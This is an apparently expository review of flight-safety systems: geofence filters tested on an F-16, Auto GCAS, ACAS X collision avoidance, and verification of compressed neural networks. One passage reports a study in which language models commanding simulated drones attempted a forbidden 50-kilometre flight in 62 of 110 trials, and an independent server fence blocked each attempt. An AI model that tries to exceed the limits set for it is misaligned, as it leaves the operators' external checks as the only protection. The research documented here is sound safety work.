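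A rule for keeping a drone out of forbidden airspace can require more braking than the aircraft can produce. Suppose a drone may approach a fence at no more than half its remaining distance per second. At 100 metres it may fly at 50 metres per second, and at 20 metres at 10. To follow that limit inwards from 100 metres, it would at first have to slow by 25 metres per second every second, five times what the quadrotor above can do. Simulating a backup manoeuvre avoids this problem, because the simulated aircraft has the same limits as the model of the real one. But the optimisation then has to calculate how the whole simulated path would change with each variable, which is slow for an aircraft. Blending avoids this calculation, but the filter then also restricts harmless movement near a boundary, such as fast flight along it.

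The blending method had already worked on a quadrotor. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) installed it on a racing drone, using a microcontroller that weighed 10 grams. A pilot flew the drone at a virtual wall at 104 kilometres per hour. It began to brake 15 metres from the wall and stopped 1.7 metres short, although the pilot kept commanding it forward. The stopping distance of about 13 metres was a seventh of the 92 metres in the earlier example, and the drone had to tilt almost 90 degrees to achieve it. A delivery drone with a parcel would presumably need much more room. In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 metres to imitate a lost radio link. The drone fell and reached 60 kilometres per hour, but the on-board filter kept working without the pilot's commands and stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground.

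### What the theorem guarantees

Singletary and his co-authors prove that if an aircraft starts with a margin of zero or more, its margin will never become negative, even if the pilot tries to break the limits. The margin can't jump from positive to negative, so it would have to reach zero first. At zero, λ is 1 and the pilot has no influence. The aircraft then follows the backup manoeuvre, which still works because of how the margin is defined.

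The proof applies to a mathematical model that differs from the real aircraft. The model treats the jet as a point that always flies where its nose is pointing. In the model, roll rate and load factor follow commands with a simple lag, and there is no wind. Airspeed is taken as given, although a hard turn slows an aircraft. Singletary and colleagues defend such simplifications by pointing to drones and walking robots that stayed within their limits under filters with even cruder models. That is a reasonable argument for trying the method on a jet, but only flight tests can show how large the errors are.

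The proof also assumes that the position and map are correct, so a position error or a mix-up of height references could still let the aircraft cross the true boundary. Geographical limits on autonomous weapons would depend on the same kinds of data.

The aircraft must also remain safe indefinitely after it finishes the backup manoeuvre. Beside a single straight fence, it can turn round and keep flying away. If there are fences on every side, it would eventually reach the opposite one, so the manoeuvre would have to end in something like a continuous circle.

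### The forerunner: automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft have carried a simpler filter for over a decade. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It is particularly valuable when g-forces have left the pilot disoriented or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground.

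The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. According to Air Combat Command, the test programme that ended in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure.

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in full control until it takes over completely, which suits a rare emergency. It would work much less well for a pilot or an AI that has to work close to a limit, since the aircraft could keep switching between two quite different sets of commands. Guardrails is meant for long flights along a boundary, with control passing gradually in both directions.

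### The flights of September 2024

The test aircraft was the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified to fly under experimental software. Singletary's team worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, they flew 14 test points (planned scenarios) over five flights. They report success in all 14.

In the altitude test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling was 22,700. The jet started just under 21,000 feet, and the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor. The jet stayed between the two. The pilot kept some control throughout and regained nearly all of it when steering away from a limit. While the pilot pushed against a limit, the jet bobbed gently up and down as control shifted back and forth between pilot and filter. A stronger handover would have damped this motion,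 but the developers decided against it to leave the pilot more authority.

The fence test began with the jet flying straight at the boundary. After about 25 seconds, Guardrails was giving very different commands from the pilot's, and it banked the jet until the jet flew parallel to the fence. For about the next half minute, the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side, but λ was close to 1, so the pilot had almost no influence on the outcome, unlike in the altitude test, where control was shared.

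Next, the team tested the fence and the floor together. The pilot approached with the nose about five degrees down, aiming to reach both limits at about the same time. Guardrails banked the jet to around 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g, which turned it away from the fence and stopped its descent. The test ended when the pilot took over and disengaged the filter.

The last tests added limits on load factor (g-force). In one of them, the pilot flew at the fence twice, from different directions. The second time, the jet also reached the floor, and the pilot pulled hard to climb. Guardrails allowed the climb but capped the command at 4 g. Pulling harder would have brought the nose up sooner, so a cap on g-force can make it harder to stay above a floor. In another test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes, and the jet again stayed inside the fence and above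 the floor.

The jet's measured load factor exceeded the limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the command rather than the load itself, and the real controls overshot in a way that the simple model doesn't predict. A fraction of a g hardly matters to a healthy pilot, but the same kind of error at a fence would put the jet in forbidden airspace. A safety margin inside the legal boundary would be the obvious remedy.

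Singletary and colleagues mention two other weaknesses. The filter began to intervene rather far above the floor, which wastes airspace. The jet also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and they suggest preventing this by limiting pitch and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The loss of speed seems more serious for an unattended drone, because an aircraft can stay within its permitted airspace and still become too slow to fly.

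Fourteen successes are encouraging but few. If the tests were independent and equally difficult, a filter that failed almost one time in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 14. By the same calculation, the corresponding failure rate for Auto GCAS, with its 1,670 pull-ups, is below 0.2%. The results also come from people with a stake in them. Singletary is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which turns this research into products. Max Cohen, Tamas Molnar and Aaron Ames work at North Carolina State University, Wichita State University and the California Institute of Technology, and the Air Force's research office funded the work. The Test Pilot School's involvement is some protection against overly optimistic reporting, though an independent evaluation would be better.

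### Human commands and AI commands

A human pilot gave the commands in all these tests, although the developers present Guardrails as a supervisor for AI too. The theorem covers both because it makes only mild assumptions about the incoming commands. But an AI might change its commands much faster than a human pilot can, which could matter because the load-factor overshoots occurred where the real controls behaved differently from the model. An AI trained with the filter on might also learn to rely on it and fly at the limit all the time. The tests give no evidence on either point. The pilot could also switch the filter off if something went wrong, which nobody could do on a drone that had lost its link.

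The X-62 can fly under AI control. Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes a programme that used dogfighting to test AI agents on the aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports that AI agents flew 27 intercepts over eight flights in April 2026. Bennet (2026), in *Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test Programs*, adds that the aircraft followed AI commands without exceeding limits set by its users. This makes it more plausible that an AI can fly within enforced limits, but it tests the blending rule only if the same software enforced those limits.

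A different project put a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in command of small drones. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that sits between the model and the drone's autopilot. The model sends a request such as "fly to this point", and the server checks it against limits on altitude, speed and position before passing it on. The autopilot keeps the drone stable by itself, but its geofence may be missing or switched off, so the server has an independent one.

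In simulation, eleven models were asked to fly a drone to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the fence. Each model received the request five times with each of two autopilot programs, for a total of 110 trials. The models declined in 48 trials and tried to comply in the other 62, so in more than half the trials safety depended on the fence rather than the model's judgement. The server blocked all 62 attempts, and no simulated drone left the permitted area. In a test with a real quadcopter in a netted cage, the server also rejected a target 30 metres outside the fence, and the drone stayed in place and then landed normally.

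These trials tested whether a drone would refuse a forbidden destination, while the Guardrails flights tested whether a moving drone would stay inside a boundary. A point 50 kilometres away is easy to recognise as forbidden, and a drone that doesn't set off never has to brake in time. Checking the destination doesn't show whether a fast drone heading for a permitted point just inside the fence would overshoot in a tailwind. This didn't matter in the cage, where speed was capped at 2 metres per second and the drone would stop in about 1.4 metres, using the earlier braking figures. At 28 metres per second, it would need something like Guardrails as well. Ramos Silva and Burke also acknowledge that they wrote their own safety tests, so the results cover only the dangers they thought of.

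Height caused the Guardrails team more trouble than the fence did. Five times in the team's own code, mixed altitude references turned "20 metres above home" into a command to fly underground. For example, if the take-off point is 50 metres above sea level and the autopilot treats 20 as a height above sea level, the target is 30 metres below the ground. Some flight software counts height downwards, so 20 means 20 metres below the starting point. In one case the zero point had moved, because the autopilot resets it to wherever it last armed its motors. A simple altitude limit may not catch such a mistake, since 20 is an ordinary value. The server's fence can't catch it either, because it is a boundary on the map with no height.

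If the server no longer has current data on the drone's state, it sensibly refuses commands to take off or fly somewhere new but still accepts commands to hold, land or return. Guardrails needs a similar rule for when it loses the drone's reliable position, because its simulated turn has to start from that position.

### Avoiding traffic inside a fence

Turning away from a geofence can lead a drone toward other aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines geofencing and collision avoidance in one filter, but only in simulation. NASA had already flown a system that does both, called ICAROUS. It runs on a small computer beside the drone's autopilot and takes control when the drone is about to break a limit. It works out which headings would bring the drone too close to another aircraft, picks a safe one, and returns to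 the planned route once the way is clear.

*Sense and Avoid Characterization of the Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations* (Consiglio, Duffy and colleagues, 2019) reports on the architecture's flight tests, called ISAAC. An eight-rotor drone flew at 10 metres per second towards either a fixed-wing drone or a Cirrus SR-22, a light aircraft with a pilot on board. Neither of these aircraft gave way, and the eight-rotor drone had to stay 1,000 or 2,000 feet from them, depending on the run. Some scenarios added a forbidden area to the north or south of its route, so it had to dodge to the other side.

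In 16 encounters with the other drone, ICAROUS always kept the required distance. In 26 encounters with the Cirrus, it failed 16 times, by between 14 and 1,000 feet. The required distances were generous, and observers on the ground thought them very cautious, so these failures were not near-collisions in the ordinary sense. All but one of them came from a combination of unsuitable settings and the small test site, where some encounters began with the aircraft already too close.

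Keeping aircraft apart also depends heavily on speed. Head-on, the two drones closed at 30 metres per second, while the Cirrus and the drone closed at about 60. In the runs that required 2,000 feet of separation, the Cirrus's route was already 1,000 feet to one side, so the drone had to move the other 1,000 feet, which takes about 30 seconds at 10 metres per second. It did best with the longest warning, 20 seconds before the predicted loss of separation.

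The remaining failure had a different cause. The drone slowed almost to a standstill for unknown reasons, though the autopilot may have been responsible. Twenty-one seconds before the closest point of approach, ICAROUS could find no heading that would work. It found changes in speed or height that would, but its decision software could only use turns. By the time a turn became possible, it was too late, and the Cirrus passed 759 feet away.

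ICAROUS also relied on ADS-B broadcasts to locate the other aircraft. Reception sometimes dropped out for up to 10 seconds during strong vibration, long enough for the Cirrus and the drone to come 600 metres closer. The tests took place in mild wind, and they don't show how ICAROUS would handle aircraft that don't broadcast.

The flight tests are relevant to the American dispute over what drones should transmit. The fixed-wing drone carried an ADS-B transmitter, which the team turned down from 40 watts to 0.4. The Cirrus still picked up the signal from at least 8 miles away, which gave about four minutes' warning. Weak transmitters might let pilots detect drones without crowding the frequency as badly, although Consiglio and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that dense traffic would require even lower power.

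The forbidden areas in these tests lay on only one side of the route. With fences on both sides and an aircraft ahead, a drone might have no manoeuvre that respects every limit, so the designers have to decide in advance which limit the software may break. Guardrails doesn't rank its limits; it uses the smallest h, whichever limit that comes from. If its developers add other aircraft to the safety function, as they propose, the software would give equal priority to a fence and an oncoming helicopter unless they also add a way to put the helicopter first.

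## Avoiding other aircraft: the ACAS X collision avoidance logic

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and gives pilots spoken instructions for avoiding them. TCAS instructed the cargo crew to descend and the Russian crew to climb. At almost the same moment, the air traffic controller, unaware of either instruction, told the Russian crew to descend. They followed the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended.

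The guidance at the time left some doubt about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that pilots must now put TCAS first, and that a controller must stop giving separation instructions to an aircraft once its crew reports that it is responding to an advisory. The two TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, which only protects people if both crews comply. Drones raise the further question of whether a person should be involved in responding to an advisory at all.

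### From fixed rules to a table

TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and calculates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be at that point. If both values are below set thresholds, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, each after a five-second delay for the pilot to react. It picks the direction that gives more vertical distance, then the gentlest advisory in that direction that still provides the required separation.

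This method relies on a single projection of the future, which is wrong if the other aircraft turns, or if a pilot reacts late or does the opposite of what the system advises. TCAS also raises many needless alarms in crowded airspace, and engineers struggle to reduce them because changing one rule can interfere with the others. In the early 2010s the FAA therefore began to support a replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X).

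ACAS X comes in several versions. ACAS Xa replaces TCAS on large crewed aircraft and, like TCAS, uses only climbs and descents. ACAS Xu is for larger drones, ACAS sXu for small ones and ACAS Xr for helicopters and similar aircraft. Drones often climb less well than airliners, so Xu and sXu can also command turns. Engineers flew an early version of Xu on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014, and the first Xu standard, DO-386, followed in December 2020. An equipment manufacturer, writing in sUAS News (*The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386*), expects drones to need Xu if they weigh more than 55 pounds and fly higher than 400 feet above the ground. Most flights under the proposed Part 108 would stay below that height, where sXu is the more likely choice.

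### A decision under uncertainty

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. The model has four parts:

- The state describes the encounter at one moment. For turns, it consists of the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two lose their vertical separation, and the last advisory.
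- The actions are the possible advisories. For turns there are five: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after each action. They allow for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for a pilot who responds late.
- The costs are large for a collision and small for issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it.

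The state includes the last advisory because a pilot who has just begun a left turn needs time to reverse it. A separate table for climbs and descents uses the height difference, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the last advisory.

The system has to penalise needless alarms, or it would order a manoeuvre whenever it detected another aircraft. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for a manoeuvre, and manoeuvring cuts the probability of collision, p, by 90%. The expected penalty is p for continuing and 0.01 + 0.1p for manoeuvring. Manoeuvring therefore has the lower expected penalty when p is greater than 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%. If the designers set the penalty for a manoeuvre at 0.001 instead, the threshold drops to 0.11%, and the system interrupts many more harmless encounters.

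This calculation assumes that the system must decide once and for all. In reality it decides again every second, so it also has to consider what it could still do later. The expected cost of action *a* in state *s* is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and the last term is the cost of the best action a′ available there. The sum runs over all possible next states. This is a recursion, because each cost depends on costs one step later. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where it already knows which states are collisions, and works backwards one step at a time. This technique is called dynamic programming.

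The recursion can reverse the answer from the simple example. Suppose the probability of collision is 2%, well above the threshold. Manoeuvring now costs 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012. If the system waits a second, there is a 90% chance that the other aircraft will prove harmless and a 10% chance that the probability of collision will rise to 20%. A manoeuvre then would reduce that probability by less, say 80%, and cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Since it would be needed only one time in ten, waiting has an expected cost of 0.005, less than half that of acting at once. But if a late manoeuvre reduced the probability by less than 45%, waiting would be the worse choice. How long the system can wait therefore depends on how quickly the aircraft can manoeuvre and how quickly a person or an automatic system carries out the advisory.

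The finished table gives no advice in two regions where another aircraft is straight ahead. In the first, the aircraft are at the same height but still far apart, and it is better to wait until it becomes clear which will end up higher. In the second, they are so close that neither a climb nor a descent would help, so an alarm would only add the model's penalty for an alarm. The second region follows correctly from the model but would be hard to explain to a pilot.

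During the flight, the computer only looks up the cost of each action in a table. Its sensors don't give an exact state, so it averages each action's costs over a set of possible states, weighted by their probability, and selects the action with the lowest average. When there are several other aircraft, it finds each action's worst result across all of them and picks the action whose worst result is least bad.

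If both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, the one with the lower radio address chooses first and sends the other a restriction such as "do not climb". Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but when one overtakes the other they should turn in opposite directions. ACAS Xu has an additional table for coordinating turns.

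### How close is too close

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz, Moss and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than one in ten such events would be an actual collision. Designers count these events because a simulation can then treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. Researchers have proposed a smaller zone for small drones.

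"Well clear" is the larger distance that pilots have to keep by looking out of the window. It has always been a matter of judgement, so standards for drones have to turn it into numbers. According to NASA's description of ACAS Xu, quoted by sUAS News, the same logic first tries to keep the drone well clear and then, if that fails, tries to avoid a collision.

Controllers keep crewed aircraft about 5 nautical miles apart, while drones typically need only 50 to 200 metres (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*). Measurement errors are more serious at these smaller distances. Suppose another drone is 1,000 metres ahead and 60 metres to one side, and the gap ahead shrinks by 50 metres per second. The two drones will be closest in 20 seconds, when they will be 60 metres apart. If the required separation is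 50 metres, there is no conflict. But if the measured sideways speed is wrong by only 1 metre per second, the predicted distance is wrong by 20 metres. That would hardly matter if the requirement were 5 nautical miles, but here the drones may actually pass 40 metres apart, closer than the required 50.

Rahman and colleagues also found that a system detects a conflict less than half the time when the breach would occur exactly at the limit of how far ahead it predicts. It checks again as the aircraft approach, so it will probably detect the conflict later, with less time to respond. In their simulations, an avoidance method that pushed the aircraft apart at their closest point did better than one that changed course only as much as necessary. A drone with imprecise sensors should therefore aim for more than the minimum distance.

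The usual measure of a collision avoidance system is the risk ratio, which in practice is the risk of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the risk without it. In simulations summarised by Katz, Moss and colleagues, TCAS has a risk ratio of about 0.125 (1/8) when only one aircraft has it, and about 0.016 (1/62) when both have it and both crews follow the advisories. The first figure is the relevant one when a drone meets a light aircraft without TCAS, because only the drone can react to an advisory.

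Any risk ratio depends on the encounters in the simulation. For TCAS and ACAS X, researchers used radar recordings, including nine months of tracks covering much of the continental United States, to build statistical models that generated large numbers of artificial encounters. No such recordings exist for new kinds of drone, so designers may have to rely on expert guesses. A ratio for sXu also can't be compared directly with one for an airliner if it counts near misses in a smaller zone. And because the ratio is an average, a system can cause a few new collisions and still have a good ratio if it prevents many others.

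Flight tests can check only a small part of the system's behavior. Developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters and later tried the system for nine months on flights across the United States. Both tests led to changes and helped find annoying alarms and the effects of faulty sensors, but they were far too small to measure how often rare events such as near collisions happen.

### Compressing the table into neural networks

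The full Xu table for turns needs hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced the number of states by a factor of 180, to 120 million, with five scores each. At four bytes per score, the table still takes up 2.4 gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) sets a target of less than 120 megabytes, to fit computers already approved for use in aircraft. Getting new aircraft hardware approved is slow and expensive, even though memory itself is cheap.

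In 2016, Julian and others proposed replacing the table with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds states from the table into the network and adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs are close to the table's scores. The aircraft then has to store only the adjusted numbers, which took up 2.4 megabytes in the 2018 version, a thousandth of the size of the thinned table.

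If a left turn scores 0.50 and a right turn 0.49, an error of only 0.02 can reverse the advice. Julian and colleagues therefore penalized errors more heavily in training if they might change the preferred action. The network then reproduced 90 to 94% of the table's turn advisories, up from 72 to 74% with an ordinary penalty. In simulated encounters it did better than the table on most measures, because it gave smoother values between the table's grid points.

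A network's advice can differ from the table's and still be safe, since two different turns may both avoid the other aircraft. But an average over simulated encounters can't rule out a rare state in which the network gives terrible advice. The standardised ACAS X still relies on tables, and the networks are research prototypes.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined a later prototype made up of 45 networks. (Sydney Katz, who led the 2025 survey, is a different person.) Each network covered one combination of the last advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation. It had 300 units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero.

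Once we know which units are replacing their input with zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But with 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units that could be doing this. The Reluplex program searches for an input that breaks a stated rule. It lets some units temporarily hold inconsistent values, repairs them one by one, and splits the problem into separate cases only when repair keeps failing. If the program establishes that no input can break the rule, it has proved the rule for every input in the range, including those between test points.

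The team checked ten rules. One was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching under certain conditions. Reluplex proved this rule for all 42 networks on which the team checked it. It proved another rule, about a distant, slower aircraft, for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. Checking one rule on a single network took about 50 hours.

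Reluplex also found a fault in one network. When the vertical separation was large and the last advisory was a weak left turn, the network was supposed to advise continuing that turn or give the all-clear. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and so disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

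These proofs were a considerable advance on testing, but they covered only ten rules, each about a single advisory. An encounter involves a series of advisories, each of which changes the starting position for the next. Every advisory could obey the ten rules and the aircraft could still collide. Katz, Barrett and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic for speed, and acknowledged that the results therefore lacked a complete mathematical guarantee.

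### Collisions that the rules did not cover

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, simulated whole encounters with the 45 networks. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and another aircraft that always flew straight, all of which made the system's task easier. They started from near collisions and calculated backwards to see whether an encounter that began outside the system's range could have led to them.

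The method found such encounters in less than a minute. In the most worrying one, the drone was already moving away from the path of a faster aircraft coming from behind, and the networks turned it back into that path. Without the system, there would have been no near collision. In another encounter, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the measured angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this caused the error.

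Random simulations produced about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same height, or roughly one in 88,000. In the failures, the aircraft with the system flew at an average of 133 feet per second (79 knots) and the other at nearly 1,000 (about 590 knots). A drone may well fly at 79 knots, but jets don't normally fly at 590 knots at low altitude. The backward calculation also found failures with an intruder at about 230 knots, a much more ordinary speed.

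Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a modified version that rounded its inputs to a grid, and only under restricted conditions. One proof, for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Another took about a minute but fixed the drone's speed at 200 feet per second and the other aircraft's at 185. Neither proof would cover a delivery drone in ordinary traffic, where speeds vary. Both show, however, that rounding can turn an intractable proof into a long list of checks.

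### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The prototype networks have become a standard test for verification programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used the ten original rules to set 186 problems and allowed 116 seconds for each. Reluplex had needed days for some of these problems. The programs are now much faster, but the networks and rules have not changed since 2017. Solving these problems quickly gives no information about the collisions Bak and Tran found.

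Recent work has also exposed weaknesses in the proofs. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In common single-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that existing verifiers prove facts about an ideal network with perfect precision, while the aircraft's computer rounds its calculations. Checking the actual code would be better, but according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the tools for this work poorly on large networks.

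Rounding has also affected the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a rule only within a small tolerance, so one program could prove a rule, another could refute it, and the judges could count both as correct. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter test in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, under which only an exact counterexample can overturn another program's proof. They acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

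Another solution is to store corrections for the network's mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested networks on every grid point of two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. Wherever a network's output differed from the original table, they stored the correct answer in a smaller table, which the computer checks before using the network. The network for turns matched the original table at 99.65% of the points, and together with its corrections it took up about 5 megabytes. The network for climbs and descents matched at 97.77% of the points and took up 223 megabytes with its corrections, which accounted for nearly all of that space.

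This guarantees agreement with the original table at every grid point, even if the network is poor. Between points, the computer uses the nearest one, so the action it chooses may not be the best for the exact position. Any fault in the original table also remains. The simplified problem is also much smaller than the real one. The version for turns fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have around ten thousand times as many states. The sizes for the simplified problem therefore don't show what a real system would need.

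### Getting approval for machine learning

Aviation authorities normally approve software by tracing each part of the code to a written requirement and testing it. This doesn't work well for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training and can't be read from its individual numbers. ACAS X was already harder to fit into this process than ordinary software because its logic is a computed table instead of rules written by people, but inspectors can at least look up any entry in the table.

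Christensen and colleagues note that existing methods have worked for some machine learning systems up to design assurance level C, the middle of five levels. The higher levels apply to functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, and wrong collision avoidance advice can be catastrophic. A concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out the evidence the agency would expect from developers, including how well a network performs on inputs outside its training data. The paper's second issue appeared in 2024, and the third is still a proposal.

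Industry and regulators are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that authorities will recognise it, so that a company that follows it would satisfy the coming regulations. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming. They argue that their correction table would satisfy several of EASA's requirements outright because it checks every grid point. This argument is strong for problems small enough to check every case, but a camera that has to recognise aircraft has far too many possible images for that.

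### When a person is too slow

TCAS assumes that the pilot always takes five seconds to respond. ACAS X instead assumes that the pilot has a certain chance of responding in each second. If that chance were one in five, the average delay would also be about five seconds, but in 11% of cases the pilot would still not have responded after ten. To allow for these slow responses, a system has to warn earlier, which leads to more alarms.

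A remote pilot takes even longer, because the alert and the command must each cross the radio link. Suppose a drone flies at 200 feet per second (118 knots) towards an aircraft approaching at the same speed. Turning at 3 degrees per second, the drone needs about 10 seconds to move 500 feet to the side, the horizontal limit of a near mid-air collision. The table adds three possible delays.

| Delay before the turn begins | Total time needed | Distance at which the alert must come |
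|---|---|---|
| None | 10 s | 4,000 ft (1.2 km) |
| 5 seconds, as TCAS assumes | 15 s | 6,000 ft (1.8 km) |
| 15 seconds, for a slow remote response | 25 s | 10,000 ft (3.0 km) |

If the drone's sensor first detects the aircraft at 5,000 feet, the two are 12.5 seconds apart, which leaves 2.5 seconds for the response. An autopilot can respond in that time, but a remote pilot almost certainly can't. Computation adds negligible delay, since the networks of Christensen and colleagues took less than a tenth of a millisecond per decision on a workstation. At ranges under a kilometre, where Amazon's delivery drone may have to act, a human could not decide in time.

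A person can contribute more before the situation becomes urgent. With a minute left, a remote pilot can call a controller or notice that the other aircraft is about to land. A person may also recognise a false alarm that an autopilot would act on. SESAR JU's *Enhanced Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Vehicles* describes a European project covering ACAS Xu and a European alternative. In this project, the function for staying well clear gives the remote pilot a better picture of the traffic, and the pilot helps to prevent collisions when normal separation fails. This is sensible for a large drone with long-range sensors and a dedicated pilot, but it would work less well for a coordinator with twenty delivery drones.

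Some developers now leave the remote pilot out of the immediate response. *Autonomous Detect-and-Avoid Capabilities Demonstrated with Expanded Flight Tests* (Wylie, 2026) describes a Vigilant Aerospace system that runs ACAS X algorithms on a small computer aboard the drone and sends avoidance commands straight to the autopilot. The pilot watches on a moving map on the ground, and so is on the loop at best. The company tested two versions on a six-rotor drone, one with only a receiver for other aircraft's transponders and a heavier one with radar to detect aircraft without transponders. The article is based on the company's account and gives neither the number of encounters nor the distances at which aircraft passed, so it is evidence that the connection to the autopilot works, but not of how safe the system is.

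The Russian crew over Überlingen obeyed the controller instead of the collision advisory. An autopilot would not have made that mistake, because it doesn't take instructions from the controller, but it would also have followed the prototype networks' advice to turn back into the path of the faster aircraft. A pilot on board who could see that aircraft might have refused. A drone's remote pilot would have to spot the error on a map and override the autopilot within seconds, over a radio link that might not be working.

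## Deciding within seconds: Amazon's delivery drone

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs up to 82 pounds (37 kilograms) and flies without anyone steering it. It takes off vertically on six propellers, then flies on wings at about 30 metres per second and drops its parcel from about 13 feet above the customer's yard. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026), Callari, Kamon and colleagues at Prime Air, Amazon's drone delivery business, compare two rules such a drone could use to choose which way to dodge a crewed aircraft in the last seconds before a collision. ("DAA" stands for detect and avoid.) The drone would need either rule only after route planning and coordination with other operators had failed to keep the two aircraft apart.

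### Little warning and little room

A large drone with long-range sensors may have a minute to deal with another aircraft. If the other aircraft isn't broadcasting its position, the MK30 can reliably detect and track it only within a kilometre, which leaves much less time. If a helicopter approaches head-on at 50 metres per second, the two close at 80 metres per second and cover that kilometre in 12.5 seconds. The software needs part of this time to work out where the helicopter is going. Low-flying aircraft such as patrol helicopters and paramotors (powered paragliders) are also harder to predict than airliners because they turn more often.

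The drone may also measure the other aircraft's direction far more accurately than its distance. A camera gives the direction precisely, but a small aircraft nearby can look like a large one far away. Comparing images from two cameras gives only a rough distance. The software calculates the aircraft's velocity from a series of these uncertain positions, so the velocity is uncertain too.

Finally, the drone can't move far to get out of the way. Callari and colleagues confine it to an imaginary tube around its planned route, with a radius of 30 metres in their main experiments. Outside the tube there may be buildings, other drones' routes or airspace above the legal ceiling. The drone moves to the edge of the tube, flies parallel to its route and begins to return 20 seconds after it started the manoeuvre. It doesn't alter the manoeuvre partway through, because new information would arrive too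 late to help much.

The drone also keeps its forward speed as close as possible to what was planned, so that it doesn't hold up drones behind it on the same route. The engineers accept that braking or accelerating would sometimes work better. NASA's ICAROUS had a similar restriction and failed to avoid a light aircraft because its software could only use turns.

### Two ways to choose a direction

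For both rules, the software predicts the closest point of approach by assuming that the other aircraft will continue in a straight line at constant speed.

Under the first rule, the drone steers directly away from where the other aircraft should be at that moment. Under the second, the software defines a "plane of danger", Callari and colleagues' term for a flat plane containing the directions in which both aircraft are travelling. The drone leaves that plane at right angles, on the side away from the other aircraft.

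Suppose the drone is flying north at 30 metres per second. It detects a helicopter at its own height, 300 metres ahead and 420 metres to the right, flying west at an estimated 40 metres per second. After ten seconds, the drone will reach the helicopter's path, and the helicopter will still be 20 metres to the right. They will be closest about a third of a second later, 12 metres apart.

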